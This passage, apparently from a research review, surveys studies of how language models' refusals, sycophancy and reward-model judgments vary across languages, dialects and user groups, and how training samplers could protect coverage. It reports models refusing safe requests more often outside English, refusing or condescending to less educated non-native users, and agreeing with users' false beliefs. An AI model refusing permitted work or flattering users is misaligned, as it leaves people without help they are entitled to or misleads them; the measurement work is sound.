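The English results count against this explanation, because the models gave harmful responses more often in English than in Swahili, even though English has far more safety data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the test used English conversations that had already drawn harmful responses from other models. Still, the models clearly had a general weakness in long conversations, which a lack of Swahili data can't explain.

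Poor translation probably lowered the rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa, where models often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The rates in both languages rose by about 12 points when native speakers took over. Marx and Dunaiski see this as evidence that translation quality is the critical factor. But the English rate rose by 15 points without translation, so much of the increase may have come from people adapting to the model's replies or from testing fewer models.

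The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4 and 99.5 percent of harmful requests across nine set-ups, including some partly in Spanish or Chinese. Both languages have plentiful text, so this is weak evidence about refusal in Hausa.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help answer it. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and still refuse to answer.

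| Models | Result | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | Opened the page | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| | Harmful answer after opening it | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| | Both, as a share of all requests | 39% | 43% | 48% |
| Four closed models | Opened the page | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| | Harmful answer after opening it | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |
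| | Both, as a share of all requests | 18% | 29% | 43% |

*Averages from Nawal and colleagues. The shares of all requests are estimates calculated from their figures for each model.*

The small models' answers became less harmful after they opened a page in response to a request in another language, but not always because they refused. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless answers that these models gave when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40 percent were real refusals. In another 51.5 percent, the models either cited language difficulties or gave an unusable answer. Counting every harmless answer as a success would make these models look safer than they are.

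Safety training can also make a model refuse safe requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One refused unsafe requests at a fairly stable rate across languages, but it wrongly refused 6.4 percent of safe requests in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages. A farmer who asks which poisons kill weevils could easily get such a refusal.

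Unnecessary refusals seem to be rare for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, found that GPT-4o refused 1.5 percent of questions in Swahili and 2.0 percent in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall. These figures count only outright refusals, not vague or mistaken advice.

### Recognizing harm and acting on it

If a model writes the scam message in Hausa, it may not have recognized the request as harmful, or it may have recognized the harm but still not refused. Researchers have looked for signs of either failure inside small open models, whose calculations they can inspect.

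In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9 percent in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. In those six languages, they refused about 10 percent of harmless requests.

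When a model reads a prompt, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction, v, associated with harm. Any prompt then gets a score:

s = h · v

The score is higher when the numbers look more like those for harmful prompts. In most languages, a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one in more than 85 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models therefore held information about harm even in languages where they rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, often below the level at which the models usually refuse.

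Raising the scores artificially restored many refusals. The researchers then built a correction using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. This correction widened the gap between the models' refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 points, but the models still answered about a third of the harmful requests.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured something different in models of similar size, using Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how a model's internal numbers change between safe and harmful prompts in English, r_E, and in another language such as Hausa, r_H. They then measured how much of the English change reappears in Hausa:

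share retained = (r_H · r_E) / (r_E · r_E)

The share would be 100 percent if harmful content changed the numbers as much along the English direction in Hausa as in English. For literal Hausa translations, it was 1.0 percent in Qwen 2.5, −0.6 percent in Mistral and −1.6 percent in Llama. In the main results, the share was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27 percent for Swahili in Llama.

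Both teams could be right. Suppose harmful prompts score an average of 10 points higher than safe ones in English but only 1 point higher in Hausa, so that Hausa retains 10 percent of the English gap. If harmful and safe Hausa scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a harmful prompt will still outscore a safe one in 92 percent of pairs. The scores would usually distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, but the signal would be too weak to make the model refuse. Oppong and colleagues also suggest that models represent harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal.

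Weak signals can't explain all the differences, though. Oppong and colleagues report negative shares for Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen 2.5, which means that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher than safe ones far more often than chance in every low-resource language. The teams used different prompts and sometimes looked at different layers, and Aziz and colleagues took their direction from ten languages rather than English alone. Any of these choices could explain the conflicting results.

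Oppong and colleagues' evidence that the models recognize harm is also limited. They found that literal translations of harmful prompts and versions adapted to local culture produced very similar internal changes in the models. This shows that the models process the two versions similarly, but not that they recognize either as harmful.

How much data a developer would need depends partly on whether the model already recognizes harm in Hausa. If it does, a few examples might be enough to teach it to refuse. If not, it may need much more Hausa text before refusal training can work.

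### Agreeing with users who are wrong

A model can also cause harm by agreeing with a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a sycophantic model would agree with a farmer who writes that a certain poison is safe to mix with cowpeas meant for eating.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured this tendency in six open models, 38 languages and 33 topics. The models didn't write anything. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one response that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how likely the model found each:

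score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Dividing by the number of tokens, N, keeps longer responses from scoring lower just because of their length. If the agreeing response scored higher, it counted as sycophantic.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
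| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

*How often each model preferred the agreeing response, from Shah and colleagues.*

All six models did worst in the five languages that rarely appear in instruction training, including Khmer and Lao. They did worse by about the same amount on neutral topics as on dangerous ones. Gemma and Sarvam-M did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones, which Shah and colleagues attribute to those models' training data and tokenizers.

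Some of the increase may come from models that couldn't tell the two responses apart. Such a model would choose the agreeing one about half the time, and four of the six models scored between 45 and 58 percent in the last group. Random choice can't explain the rates on dangerous topics that exceeded 70 percent, but a model might also prefer the wording of one response for reasons unrelated to agreement.

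Shah and colleagues found that several models were more sycophantic in languages whose words their tokenizers split into more pieces. They call this causal evidence, but languages with inefficient tokenization also tend to have less training data, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Another measure can show whether the language itself changes the answer. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts cases in which a model agrees with a statement in one language but not in any of five others. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) compares matched Hindi and English prompts, but it has only 50 per language, so a single answer changes a score by 2 points.

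### Other explanations for the language gap

Unsafe answers in low-resource languages could come from a lack of safety data, weak pretraining, bad translations of the test or poor comprehension. Studies also disagree about which languages are low-resource. Shah and colleagues classify Hindi as low-resource, Aziz and colleagues put it in a middle group, and Nawal and colleagues count it as higher-resource.

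Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes statistically. They collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Running most models at several settings gave 61 configurations. They modeled the chance of a safe response as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

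The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, γ is the difficulty the language adds, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If α is 1, δ is 0 and θ is 2 points higher than β, the chance of a safe response in English is 88 percent. If γ and τ are both 0.5 in Swahili, that chance falls to 73 percent.

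Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although a few serious mistranslations produced extreme values. The statistical model has to assume that most values of τ are close to zero, so the separation depends partly on that assumption. Nawal and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler method. Across their ten models, harmful requests in Igbo led to an opened page 27.5 points more often than the same requests in English. The gap was still 23.3 points when they kept only the most faithful translations.

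The results also show that a shortage of data in a language doesn't always make a model less safe in it. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe responses at the highest rate in English. These included every Grok and DeepSeek configuration, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The 22 configurations come from only a few models, so they are not 22 independent results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, and found signs of this in only 2.2 percent of responses.

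In less capable models or other languages, comprehension can matter much more. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3 32B understood 87 percent of prompts in Nigerian Pidgin but only 8 percent in Yoruba. Models that understood Pidgin better gave fewer harmful responses (correlation −0.76). In Yoruba the correlation was slightly positive (0.25), and harm rates were low mainly because models hadn't engaged with the requests. Better pretraining in Yoruba could therefore make a model more dangerous at first, if it learned to follow harmful requests before it learned to refuse them.

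*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) offers some evidence against comprehension as the main cause. Five models understood 97 percent of English slurs and 89 percent of Bangla ones, but repeated the offensive words in about 93 percent of responses in both languages. However, rates this close to 100 percent left little room for a difference to appear.

Scoring errors can also create or hide a gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) first found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages, then found higher rates with its own evaluator, perhaps because that evaluator could process longer responses. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* warns that AI judges are probably less reliable in low-resource languages, and most of the studies in this section rely on AI judges.

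Pretraining and safety training are the hardest to separate, because languages that lack one usually lack the other. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out that weak pretraining could stop a model from recognizing harm, while missing safety data could stop it from refusing. Testing this would require training data broken down by language and models that differ only in pretraining or only in safety training. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusal training in English can carry over to other languages, so a lack of safety data in a language doesn't always leave its speakers unprotected. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) finds weaker effects in languages with extremely little text, and especially for culture-specific harms, which require local knowledge.

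None of these studies examines an adaptive sampler. Zhang, Patel and colleagues come closest, because they collected ten responses to each prompt, much as a trainer collects rollouts. Prompts in low-resource languages more often got a mix of safe and unsafe responses, and English prompts got such a mix least often. A sampler that favors prompts with mixed rewards would therefore tend to select harmful prompts more often in those languages than in English.

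Those were finished models, though, and earlier in training a model might almost never refuse in Swahili. The same sampler would then skip most of these prompts. Aziz and colleagues measured an average refusal rate of 43.9 percent, but they collected only one response to each prompt, so this rate doesn't show how many prompts would produce mixed groups.

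## Audits across dialects, countries and user groups

Counting prompts by language can't show how well training covers different groups who speak the same language. A Hausa speaker with weevils in her cowpeas may well write to the model in English, and a sampler that balances languages would then count her request with those of people in Ohio. Most audits in this section compare groups of English speakers. Some test the reward models that many samplers rely on, and one trains models on one group's prompts and tests them on another's.

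### Reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 open reward models judge responses equally well in African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English, the paper's term for the standard variety. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak AAL, which has its own grammar and pronunciation.

The researchers started from RewardBench, a test set in which every prompt has a better and a worse response. A reward model is right about an example if it gives the better response the higher score. The researchers removed examples with computer code, which left 1,843, and used two sets of rules to rewrite the prompts and responses in African American Language (AAL). One set changes the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the other respells words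 to reflect pronunciation.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions, with average accuracy falling from 78 to 74 percent. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 were statistically significant. One reward model ranked a refusal first when the iPhone question was in standard English but ranked the answer "1234" first when it was in AAL. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model ranked a supportive answer first in standard English but a flat refusal first in AAL.

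The rules produce some odd text, which may explain part of the loss. In the iPhone example, they changed the refusal to refer to "deh owner of deh device" but left "1234" unchanged, so the refusal's strange spelling may have affected the reward model's score. AAL speakers who had checked the respelling rules rated the resulting text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

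Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored the standard English versions of RewardBench responses higher than the versions rewritten in African American Language (AAL) by rules. For 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAL significantly higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models aren't designed to score. Still, the evidence that reward models score AAL lower in general is much weaker than the evidence that they misjudge text rewritten by these rules.

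When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 models scored a reply in standard English above the same reply in AAL. Some users may want replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a later audit, found smaller and less consistent preferences. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both standard English and AAL, each with the same correct answer. Eight models had a significant preference, but the effects were small and changed direction with the task. On average, the models favored standard English for problems about algorithms and AAL for logic and planning.

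The language models themselves still do worse in AAL. Yang found lower accuracy on AAL problems in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5. In a separate test of nine small models, AAL wording lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

### What biased scores could do to a sampler

No study appears to have run an adaptive sampler with these reward models, so their effect on selection is a matter of inference. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to label pairs of responses. Each correct label pushes the trained model towards the better response, and each wrong label pushes it equally far towards the worse one. If the reward model's accuracy is a, the average push per pair is

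net push = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

This is 0.56 at the average accuracy for standard English and 0.48 at the average for AAL, so the model would learn about a seventh less from each AAL prompt. If the reward model's errors were random, the sampler could compensate by drawing AAL prompts about 17 percent more often. But if the reward model consistently penalized refusals in AAL, drawing more of these prompts would reinforce the mistake.

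A rule that selects prompts with low scores could take too many AAL prompts or too few. Suppose its cutoff selects 10 percent of standard English prompts. If AAL prompts score a quarter of a standard deviation lower for reasons unrelated to quality, the rule would select about 15 percent of them. If they score that much higher, it would select about 6 percent. In Yang's results, the direction of the preference changes with the task, so a sampler might select too many AAL prompts about algorithms and too few about planning, while the total number of AAL prompts looked normal.

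Selecting prompts with high reward variance could gradually remove African American Language (AAL) from the model's replies if the model sometimes answered in AAL and sometimes in standard English, and the reward model scored standard English higher. At Meta, the same process may have reinforced English replies to Hindi speakers.

Entropy could also mislead a sampler. Yang found that model uncertainty was higher on the AAL version of a problem in 93 percent of pairs, but in a related test the uncertainty of the generated answers barely changed. A sampler that estimates response entropy from prompt entropy to save computation would therefore select AAL prompts too often.

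Bias can also affect which prompts reach the sampler. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 models rated AAL speakers as more toxic than speakers of standard English, and 16 rated them as less intelligent, though the average differences were modest. A developer who used such a model to filter toxic conversations out of the prompt pool would probably remove too many AAL prompts.

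### How alignment changed older models

An audit of finished models can't show whether a gap began in pretraining or alignment training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tried to find out by testing nine models before, during and after alignment training. All were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 or Mistral, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

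The dialect test used transcripts of a word game from the United States, India and Nigeria. One player describes a secret word, and the model has to guess it. Stanford HAI's article about the research, *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), gives the example of "chicken". A Nigerian player described it as something people eat with jollof rice around Christmas, while an American said it could be made into strips. The test therefore measures local knowledge as well as dialect.

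Before alignment training, the Llama base model guessed about 5 percent of the words and the Mistral base model about 8 percent, with little difference between countries. Fine-tuning one Mistral model raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Most of this increase happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the later preference training changed the gap much less.

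All three groups gained from the fine-tuning, but unequally. The fine-tuning data may have favored American English, or the base models may already have understood American players better but followed the game's instructions too poorly for the difference to show.

The results for nine languages were more encouraging. Although the developers had focused mainly on English, alignment training improved reading comprehension in most of the languages and never reduced it significantly. On a second test, in which models had to find answers in a passage, two model families, Tülu and Starling, improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

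Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to non-English examples that had slipped into the fine-tuning data. About 13 percent of Tülu's examples were not in English, while Zephyr's data were 99.9 percent English. Every model family got worse at Bengali on the second test. Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none. The families also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the language mix caused the results. But it suggests that a moderate share of other languages can help a great deal, and that filtering for English could remove that benefit without anyone noticing.

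To compare opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched each country's, using the same kind of divergence that Pandia and colleagues used to compare subsets of data. The Llama base model's answers matched Nigerians' answers more closely than Americans', by 2.5 points. After alignment training, they matched Americans' more closely, by 3.5 points. Relative to agreement with the United States, the model's agreement with Jordan and China also fell, while its agreement with Germany and Australia changed little.

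In another experiment relevant to prompts that training leaves out, Ryan and colleagues used Starling's reward model to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. The resulting ranking of 19 countries closely matched Americans' opinions in Gallup polls. But the language model trained with that reward model kept preferences close to those of its base model instead of adopting the ranking.

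The researchers think questions like these probably didn't come up in preference training, so the reward model didn't affect the answers. By the same reasoning, if preference training never includes questions about storing cowpeas, the model would keep whatever approach it learned earlier. This was fortunate for Starling because the reward model was biased, but skipping a prompt can also leave harmful behavior uncorrected.

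### Training on one group and testing on another

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, come closest to testing what happens to users whose requests training leaves out. They took English prompts from WildChat, with the answers that OpenAI's models had given, and grouped them in three ways:

- by period
- by type of user, which combines when people first appeared in the log with how many prompts they sent per day
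- by place, using nine cities, states and regions such as California, Moscow and Tokyo

For each test, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small model. The "inside" copy learned from the group under test and the "outside" copy from a different group. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers to 100 new prompts from the group under test. They did this for 192 combinations of groups and three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

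| Groups differ by | Outside copy lost | Outside copy won | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

*Averages from Seegmiller and Preum. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the log scored 0.96.*

The outside copy lost an average of 73 percent of comparisons. The paper describes these results as large performance drops, but the figure doesn't show how much worse the copy's answers were, since a model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose every comparison.

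The gap was smallest for periods, partly because the inside copy trained on all the months up to the test and so shared much of its training period with the outside copy. The result for types of user is harder to explain. The outside copy lost almost as often as it did for places, even though prompts from different types of user were fairly similar and prompts from different places had very little in common.

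Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, and one person's prompts could appear in both the training and test data. The inside copy may therefore have been trained on prompts nearly identical to the test prompts. A few people may also have written a large share of the prompts from some places. Two of the published examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for "vividly detailed" stories. If this pattern is common, the study partly measures the benefit of training on a person's own earlier prompts.

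The design also compares two extremes, a copy trained only on the group's prompts and a copy trained on none of them. Companies train on prompts from many groups, and that mix probably transfers better than prompts from any single group. Adding a third copy, trained on every group except the one in question, would test neglect more closely. The study shows that the source of the prompts can matter for small models, even within English, but it doesn't measure how much users lose when a sampler reduces their share from, say, 2 percent to 1 percent.

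None of the nine places is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. People in many countries may also be missing from logs in their own languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares how often people used each language with how well models scored in it. Languages with average scores below about 65 percent were mostly used less than a hundredth as much as English, and above that level use generally rose with the score. This fits the idea that people stop using a model or switch to English when it handles their language badly, although low-scoring languages may also have fewer speakers online.

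### English proficiency and education

Switching to English may not solve the problem for someone who writes it with difficulty. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English at different levels of skill. They separately varied content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. 34 open models answered 5,000 of these prompts, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

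When a prompt was one level higher on one quality, on a four-level scale, the answer generally scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A prompt at the top level for one quality would therefore get an answer scoring 0.12 to 0.42 points higher than one at the bottom. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they tended to reproduce weak organization and limited vocabulary, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants help with a job application.

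Part of this effect may come from missing information rather than poor English. To lower the content level, the translating model made the request vaguer, but the judge still scored the answer against a complete translation of the original. Missing information can't easily explain the effect of mechanics, which was also among the largest. The prompts simulate only Chinese speakers, so Hausa speakers' English might cause different problems.

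As with Hausa prompts, a rule that favors low scores would probably select more of these prompts, while Meta's "quality" criterion would select fewer.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), the best-known audit by users' education, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short user biography. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer nearly 11 percent of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography.

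Some of the refusals were condescending, and a few imitated broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have taught the models to treat such users differently, but they didn't test this. Few people introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies they invented were caricatures. The results are also too old to describe current models. But the method may be getting more realistic, because chatbots that remember earlier conversations can learn these facts about their users.

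### Age and disability

Children may get less suitable answers when nothing in a request shows their age. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hints that a child was writing raised child-safety scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. The models could evidently give better answers than they did by default. A developer can't count children's prompts reliably, because those most likely to get unsuitable answers look like adults' prompts.

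The evidence on older people is mostly about who uses chatbots. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a small study of moral judgments, 9 of 74 older participants had ever used a language model, compared with 47 of 56 younger ones. A prompt pool drawn from user traffic would contain few requests from older people like these. The figures don't show whether older people who use chatbots get worse answers.

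Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, compared 234 ordinary questions with versions that mention one of nine types of disability. For example, one pair asks how parents can support children's education at home, and how they can support children with vision impairments. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5 percent lower:

share worse = pairs with (ordinary score − disability score) ≥ 0.05 × ordinary score, divided by all pairs

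When another model judged the quality of the answers, the share of pairs in which the disability version scored lower ranged from 23 to 57 percent across 21 models. This measure ignores pairs in which the disability version scored higher, so random variation in scores could push the share to nearly half without any bias. The mistakes in the answers are stronger evidence of bias. For instance, one model recommended Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments.

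The questions in *AccessEval* are about disability and could come from a parent or teacher, so they don't test how models answer disabled people's own requests. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive users of language models, citing studies of blind, autistic and other users. A company's logs may therefore contain many prompts from disabled people but no way to tell which ones they are.

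Speech recognition can distort a request before the model sees it. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested systems on the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech harder to control and understand. Every system was less accurate when the dysarthria was more severe. If a company stores only the transcript, the prompt pool will contain a garbled version of the request. The sampler may then skip it as impossible, or the model may learn to answer a question the user didn't ask.

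### Groups that the records leave out

To calculate a group's inclusion probability, a developer must know which prompts came from that group. WildChat's records include the time, the language, an approximate location and a scrambled IP address. They don't include age, education, disability, race or first language, so nobody can directly measure how often a sampler selects prompts from groups defined by these traits. Researchers can still write test prompts to represent these groups, as most of the audits above did, but this measures how a model answers the prompts, not how often a sampler selects the groups' real ones.

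The people who judge responses are often just as hard to identify. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described the demographics of InstructGPT's annotators, but that most human-written preference datasets since then omit them. PRISM is an exception.

Guessing users' group membership from their text is unreliable. RewardBench has no dialect labels, so Mire and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets and census data about the neighborhoods they came from. It gave human-written African American Language (AAL) an average AAL score of only 0.39, and the prompts they had rewritten into AAL 0.15. Public preference data scored between 0.05 and 0.08, which suggests that AAL is rare there, though the classifier might miss much of the AAL in longer, more formal text.

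There are good reasons not to record more about users. People tell chatbots about illnesses and disabilities that they may not want a company to store, and a few details together can identify someone. Suppose 400 of the 200,000 people in a log write in Hausa, and 1 percent of those 400 are blind. The label "blind Hausa speaker" would then apply to only four people, and their conversations could easily reveal who they are. Mire and colleagues also warn that models that understand AAL better could increase surveillance of people who already face a lot of it.

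These risks are a strong argument against labeling every user, but a developer can check a sampler without doing that. It could pay volunteers to describe themselves and share some of their prompts, keep their details separate from the conversations, and publish only totals for large groups. If the volunteers in one group supplied 1,000 prompts and the sampler selected 10 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's prompts resemble one another. Even a careful panel would probably miss some of the people with the most to lose from disclosure, because they would be the least likely to volunteer.

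## Trials of samplers and training mixes that protect coverage

Developers can try to prevent neglect by reserving part of each batch for small groups, favoring groups they have seldom sampled, giving extra weight to whichever group does worst, or changing how much each rater counts. Researchers have tested versions of all these methods, but mostly in settings that differ from adaptive alignment training in some important way.

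### Quotas and floors

A quota fixes a group's share of the training prompts, while a floor sets only a minimum. Dobler and colleagues used the simplest quota in their multilingual run. Their program chose a task and then picked one of the 11 languages with equal probability, so each got about 9 percent of the draws. They compared this run with single-language training, not with an unequal mix, so the results don't show how much the equal shares helped. Meta's stratified sampling by language may also work like a quota, but Meta hasn't disclosed its targets.

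*COMPASS* (2026) trains a small add-on to the model for each target language. It always uses all of that language's own data and uses an adaptive sampler only to choose extra data from other languages. The extra data amount to between 0.2 and 2 times the target language's own, so the target language always supplies at least a third of the mix.

A quota can apply to the prompts a trainer draws or to the useful groups, meaning the groups of rollouts the model can learn from. In the earlier pool, the model has a pass rate of 0.5 in English and 0.02 in Hausa. Reserving 10 percent of the draws for Hausa gives it only 1.6 percent of the useful groups. If the developer instead wants Hausa to supply 10 percent of the useful groups in a batch of 512, it needs about 51. Only 15 percent of Hausa prompts produce a useful group from eight rollouts, so the trainer would have to try about 343 of them, compared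 with 464 English prompts for the rest of the batch. Hausa would then use 42 percent of all the rollouts. If the Hausa pass rate were exactly zero, the trainer would never fill the quota.

Floors also compete with each other. A floor of 2 percent for each of 40 languages takes up 80 percent of every batch.

*DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) scales up the rewards for prompts from rarer subject areas without changing how prompts are sampled. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this scaling when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so DISCO drops that division. In its strongest version, the weight is inversely proportional to an area's share of the data, so a prompt from an area with 2 percent of the data gets 25 times the weight of one from an area with 50 percent.

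### A bonus for seldom-sampled languages

Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, tested a sampler that chooses languages by their results. It uses an upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard way to balance options that look good against options nobody has tried much. Each language gets the score

UCB = average loss + c × √(ln t / (n + 1))

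The average loss is high when the model handles the language badly. The bonus depends on n, the number of times the sampler has drawn the language; t, the number of rounds of score updates so far; and c, which sets the size of the bonus. In most of the experiments c is 0.1, so by round 1,000 a language drawn 9 times gets a bonus of 0.083, and one drawn 999 times gets 0.008. The sampler then turns the scores into probabilities, drawing languages with higher scores more often.

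The sampler gives a language it has never drawn a score above the current maximum, so that language remains the most likely choice until the sampler draws it. After that, the language has no guaranteed share, although its probability never falls to zero.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, which helps skills learned in English carry over to other languages. They then fine-tuned the models on three English tasks: finding names, labeling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the models on the same tasks in up to 65 languages. The experiment did not involve preferences or rollouts.

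| Model | No training on translations | Uniform sampling | UCB sampling | Fixed set of 40 varied languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 64.1 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.5 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| mBERT | 56.3 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 60.7 |
| mDeBERTa v3 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| mmBERT | 54.7 | 61.2 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.5 |

*Average scores over three tasks and three runs, from Nguyen and colleagues.*

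The UCB sampler scored an average of 0.67 points higher than uniform sampling with XLM-R and 0.60 points higher with Gemma. It won 64 percent of 441 comparisons with XLM-R, each covering one task, language and run, but only 51 percent with Gemma. Gemma's average also varied by about 2 points between runs, so its gain could easily be due to chance. A fixed set of 40 languages, chosen for variety before training, beat the UCB sampler on Gemma by one point. On the four other models, the UCB sampler and uniform sampling scored within 0.3 points of each other.

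With XLM-R, the languages missing from the model's pretraining data gained most, and their average rose from 53.1 with uniform sampling to 54.5. The average for low-resource languages included in pretraining fell slightly, from 55.9 to 55.7. The languages the sampler drew most included Tswana and Tamil, but also Hindi, Malay and Hebrew, so it didn't favor only languages with little text. Hebrew rose above 4 percent of the draws, compared with an equal share of 1.6 percent.

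In Nguyen and colleagues' training, a high loss always gives the model something to learn from. The sampler would probably work less well under GRPO, because many of the extra draws would go to languages whose rollouts all fail.

*DUMP* (2025) adapts the same formula to reinforcement learning on several datasets, but replaces the average loss with the size of the advantages. If each language were a separate dataset, Hausa's advantages would be near zero while its rollouts kept failing, and only the bonus would cause it to be sampled again. Sampling Hausa occasionally could still be valuable, because the trainer could see when the model had begun to succeed in it.

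### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group has little influence on it. Group-robust training instead looks for the model θ that minimizes the loss under the least favorable weighting of the groups:

minimize over θ: the maximum over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

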